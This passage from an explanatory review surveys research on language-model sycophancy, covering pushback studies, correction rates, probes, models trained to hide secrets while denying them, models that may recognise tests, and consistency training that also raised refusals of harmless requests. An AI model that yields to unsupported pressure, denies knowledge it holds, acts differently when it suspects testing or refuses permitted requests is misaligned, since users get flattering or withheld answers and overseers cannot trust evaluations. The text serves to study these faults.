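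Both methods discard many of the questions that a frame affects most. When Huang and Zhang sampled each moral question 21 times, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. But the model answered most questions unanimously, and these contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions. A single suppression rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, so it is better to report separate rates for facts the model always gets right and facts it usually gets right.

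Huang and Zhang found another selection effect, caused by which answer they placed in the conversation. When they used a model's less common answer, pushback usually made the model return to its more common one, almost regardless of the pushback's content. The switch mostly reflects the model's usual answer, though it looks like deference to the user.

### Rewarding models that accept good evidence

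A model that never changed its answer would get the best possible score on all of these measures. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early study of pushback, acknowledged this problem in its own evaluation. A test of suppression therefore needs a matching test in which the model should change its answer.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure two rates. The first is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one without evidence and asks whether the model is sure. The second is how often the model corrects a wrong answer when it receives a reference note. These are the averages over four datasets:

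| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Qwen3-8B accepts corrections nearly as often as Llama-3.1-8B but yields far less often to pressure without evidence, so it doesn't simply refuse to change its answers. This comparison works only if the evidence is good. On TruthfulQA, the notes corrected only 7–17% of wrong answers, perhaps because many of the notes, which came from Wikipedia pages, didn't settle the question. When Ma and colleagues presented the same notes as the user's own claims, each model's average correction rate fell by 7 to 15 points.

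In the worked example, the developer could give the model a reliable note with the right answer to each of the 200 questions it got wrong, once with the sentence about the dog and once without. This would also show whether sadness makes the model worse at using evidence. Training against pressure often weakens correction too, and Shapira and colleagues found the same with warning prompts. The developer should therefore set a minimum correction rate before looking at how far suppression has fallen.

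The test should also separate harmful changes of answer from useful ones, since pushback sometimes makes a model check its work. On arithmetic problems in Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges. When the user gave the opposite opinion, Sonnet abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and abandoned right answers 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If the test only counted changed answers, both models would appear to have the same fault.

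### What probes add

When a model doesn't give the correct answer, its behaviour alone can't show whether it failed to retrieve that answer or retrieved it and then wrote something else. If a probe still finds the correct answer in the activations, that would suggest the second explanation. A probe might also detect when the context is close to making the model abandon a correct answer.

A frame can change what the probe measures. The probe used by Lampinen and colleagues, for example, reversed only on the subject under discussion. The developer therefore has to check the probe inside the frame, using true and false statements about the same subject as the test. If the probe's accuracy drops, the developer can't tell from an ordinary model whether the probe is at fault, because nobody knows independently what the model represents.

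Researchers can get round this by building models whose hidden knowledge they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it.
- Another model follows an instruction encoded in the prompt but won't reveal what the instruction says.
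- The third answers questions in ways that assume the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

They first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For the gender model, they asked questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. When the prompt didn't state the gender, the original model did no better than chance, but the trained model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated it. The trained model therefore had the information and could use it.

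A detector should find the secret in the trained model but not in the original. The team gave the output of each detection method to a smaller model, the auditor, and asked it to guess the secret. When the auditor saw ordinary replies, adding information from the trained model's activations usually improved its guesses. The same information from the original model didn't help, except for the encoded instructions, which the original could already partly decode. Without that comparison, the team might have attributed a signal already present in the original model to their training.

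The simplest methods worked best with the gender and encoded-instruction models. In one, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", which the model completed by revealing the secret. In a similar method, the model wrote the user's next message. Both let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time with these models, but neither worked well on the secret word. A developer could test for suppression the same way, by starting the reply to a sad user with "The correct date is" and checking whether the model gives the right date.

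Artificial models can also make a detector look better than it is. In an earlier draft of the study, the team trained the word-game and gender models without unrelated conversations. This left traces of the secrets throughout the activations, which made the internal methods unrealistically effective. In the later version, unrelated examples outnumbered those about the secret by at least ten to one.

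Even a good detector can miss knowledge that the model isn't using. When someone asks directly for a secret, the model can refuse without retrieving it, so the secret leaves a trace in the activations for only some replies. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

These models withhold information because they were trained to, whereas a sad or opinionated user causes suppression without any such training. A closer test would compare a model trained to withhold particular facts only when the user is upset with a model that never learned those facts. A detector that flags only the first would at least distinguish withheld knowledge from ignorance when the user is upset. It could still miss suppression that arises naturally, since the model might then not retrieve the fact at all.

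### When the test looks like a test

The format of a test is itself part of the context. A model given a thousand multiple-choice questions in a row, which look little like conversations with upset users, may recognise that it is being tested and answer more carefully than usual. If so, a low suppression rate in the test wouldn't carry over to ordinary use.

Huang and Zhang cite work by Ivanov and Africa, who replayed conversations from live use to make their evaluation harder for models to recognise. Models' sycophancy rankings were unstable under these more realistic conditions. This may be because models were less able to tell they were being tested, but real conversations also differ from benchmarks in many other ways. Recognising a test could also explain the model's partial recovery at the end of Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation. However, the message that mentioned an evaluation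 also asked the model to review its replies, which could have caused the recovery instead.

Shapira and colleagues' private-grader test has this problem because both conditions mentioned a score, which made them look like tests. A model that tries harder to please people in ordinary conversation might not have done so in either condition.

One remedy is for the developer to vary the appearance of the test too, asking the same questions in an exam format and inside realistic messages, each with and without the frame. If the frame lowers accuracy by 3 points in the exam format and 10 in the realistic messages, the exam understates the loss by 7 points. If the model is just more accurate in exams, with or without the frame, the two losses should be about equal and the exam result is still useful.

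Knowing which conversations the model recognised as tests would also help. The developer can ask the model, but only in a copy of the conversation, because the question suggests that something unusual is going on. A "no" doesn't rule out recognition, since the model may describe its own assumptions incorrectly.

### Training on the same pairs of prompts

The prompt pairs that measure suppression can also be used to train a model to resist it. In consistency training, a model learns to respond to a framed prompt as it would to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two ways of doing this.

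Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed earlier, trains a model on its own written answers. The model first answers a plain question. Researchers then add a user's preference for a wrong option to the prompt and train the model to give its original answer anyway. Nobody has to write the answers, and they are never out of date. Outdated answers can lower accuracy. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, for example, cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

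Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream. It adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = average of (activation on framed prompt − original activation on plain prompt)²

The average covers all layers and the words that the two prompts share at the end, after the user's opinion. The original activation comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The idea came from activation patching. Copying activations from the plain prompt into the framed one at every layer in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

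The table shows how often three larger models avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, with their accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions in brackets.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

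Both methods helped the Gemma models considerably without lowering their accuracy. The gains for Gemini were small, though it had less room to improve. (The figures cover all questions, so they aren't suppression rates.)

The same training can make a model refuse harmless requests. On one set of prompts designed to obtain harmful help, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they chose their training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce it. They also warn that models could learn to ignore too much of the prompt.

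The main danger of training on these pairs is that the model learns to answer exactly as it would have without the user's comment, and so ignores good corrections as well as bad ones. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their results can't show whether this happened. The sycophancy data in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) have the same limitation, because every added opinion favours a wrong option.

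Gupta and colleagues tested both correct and wrong suggestions. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, a third method that matches attention patterns, and a fourth from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. For a fair comparison, they used questions that the models answered wrongly on their own, then suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

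The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All the training examples placed it before the question. When the researchers put it at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. The attention heads that had carried suggestions before training still carried most of the ones the models followed. Training had evidently weakened the mechanism in the situations the examples covered, but had not removed it.

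A trained model that favours one answer can also appear to resist suggestions. After training with the rate-matching method, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions when no suggestion was given, so it would seem to resist any user who suggested A, B or C. A stricter count that corrected for this preference removed much of Gemma's apparent resistance to suggestions placed after the options.

Gupta and colleagues then tried to make BCT more selective. In one version, they trained the model to give the correct answer when the suggestion was right and to keep its own correct answer when the suggestion was wrong. This mostly made the training less effective, and correct suggestions still lost as much influence as wrong ones. Varying the suggestion's position extended the protection to suggestions at the end of the prompt but did not make it more selective. Both models are small and answered immediately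 with a letter, so a model that can reason about a suggestion first might learn the distinction more easily.

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well to begin with. Gupta and colleagues report that when Africa and Mani applied it to models that were already sycophantic, the models became more so. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers seems more promising. In one experiment Gupta and colleagues cite, the suggestions were right half the time, so a model couldn't earn the most reward by always following or always ignoring them. After training, the models performed as well as before when the suggestion was right.

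Whatever the method, the developer can't use the same frames for training and testing. A model trained on the sentence about the dog may do well on that sentence and still fail when the user mentions a divorce, or mentions the dog after the question. The test should include some kinds of frame, positions and correct suggestions that are absent from the training data.
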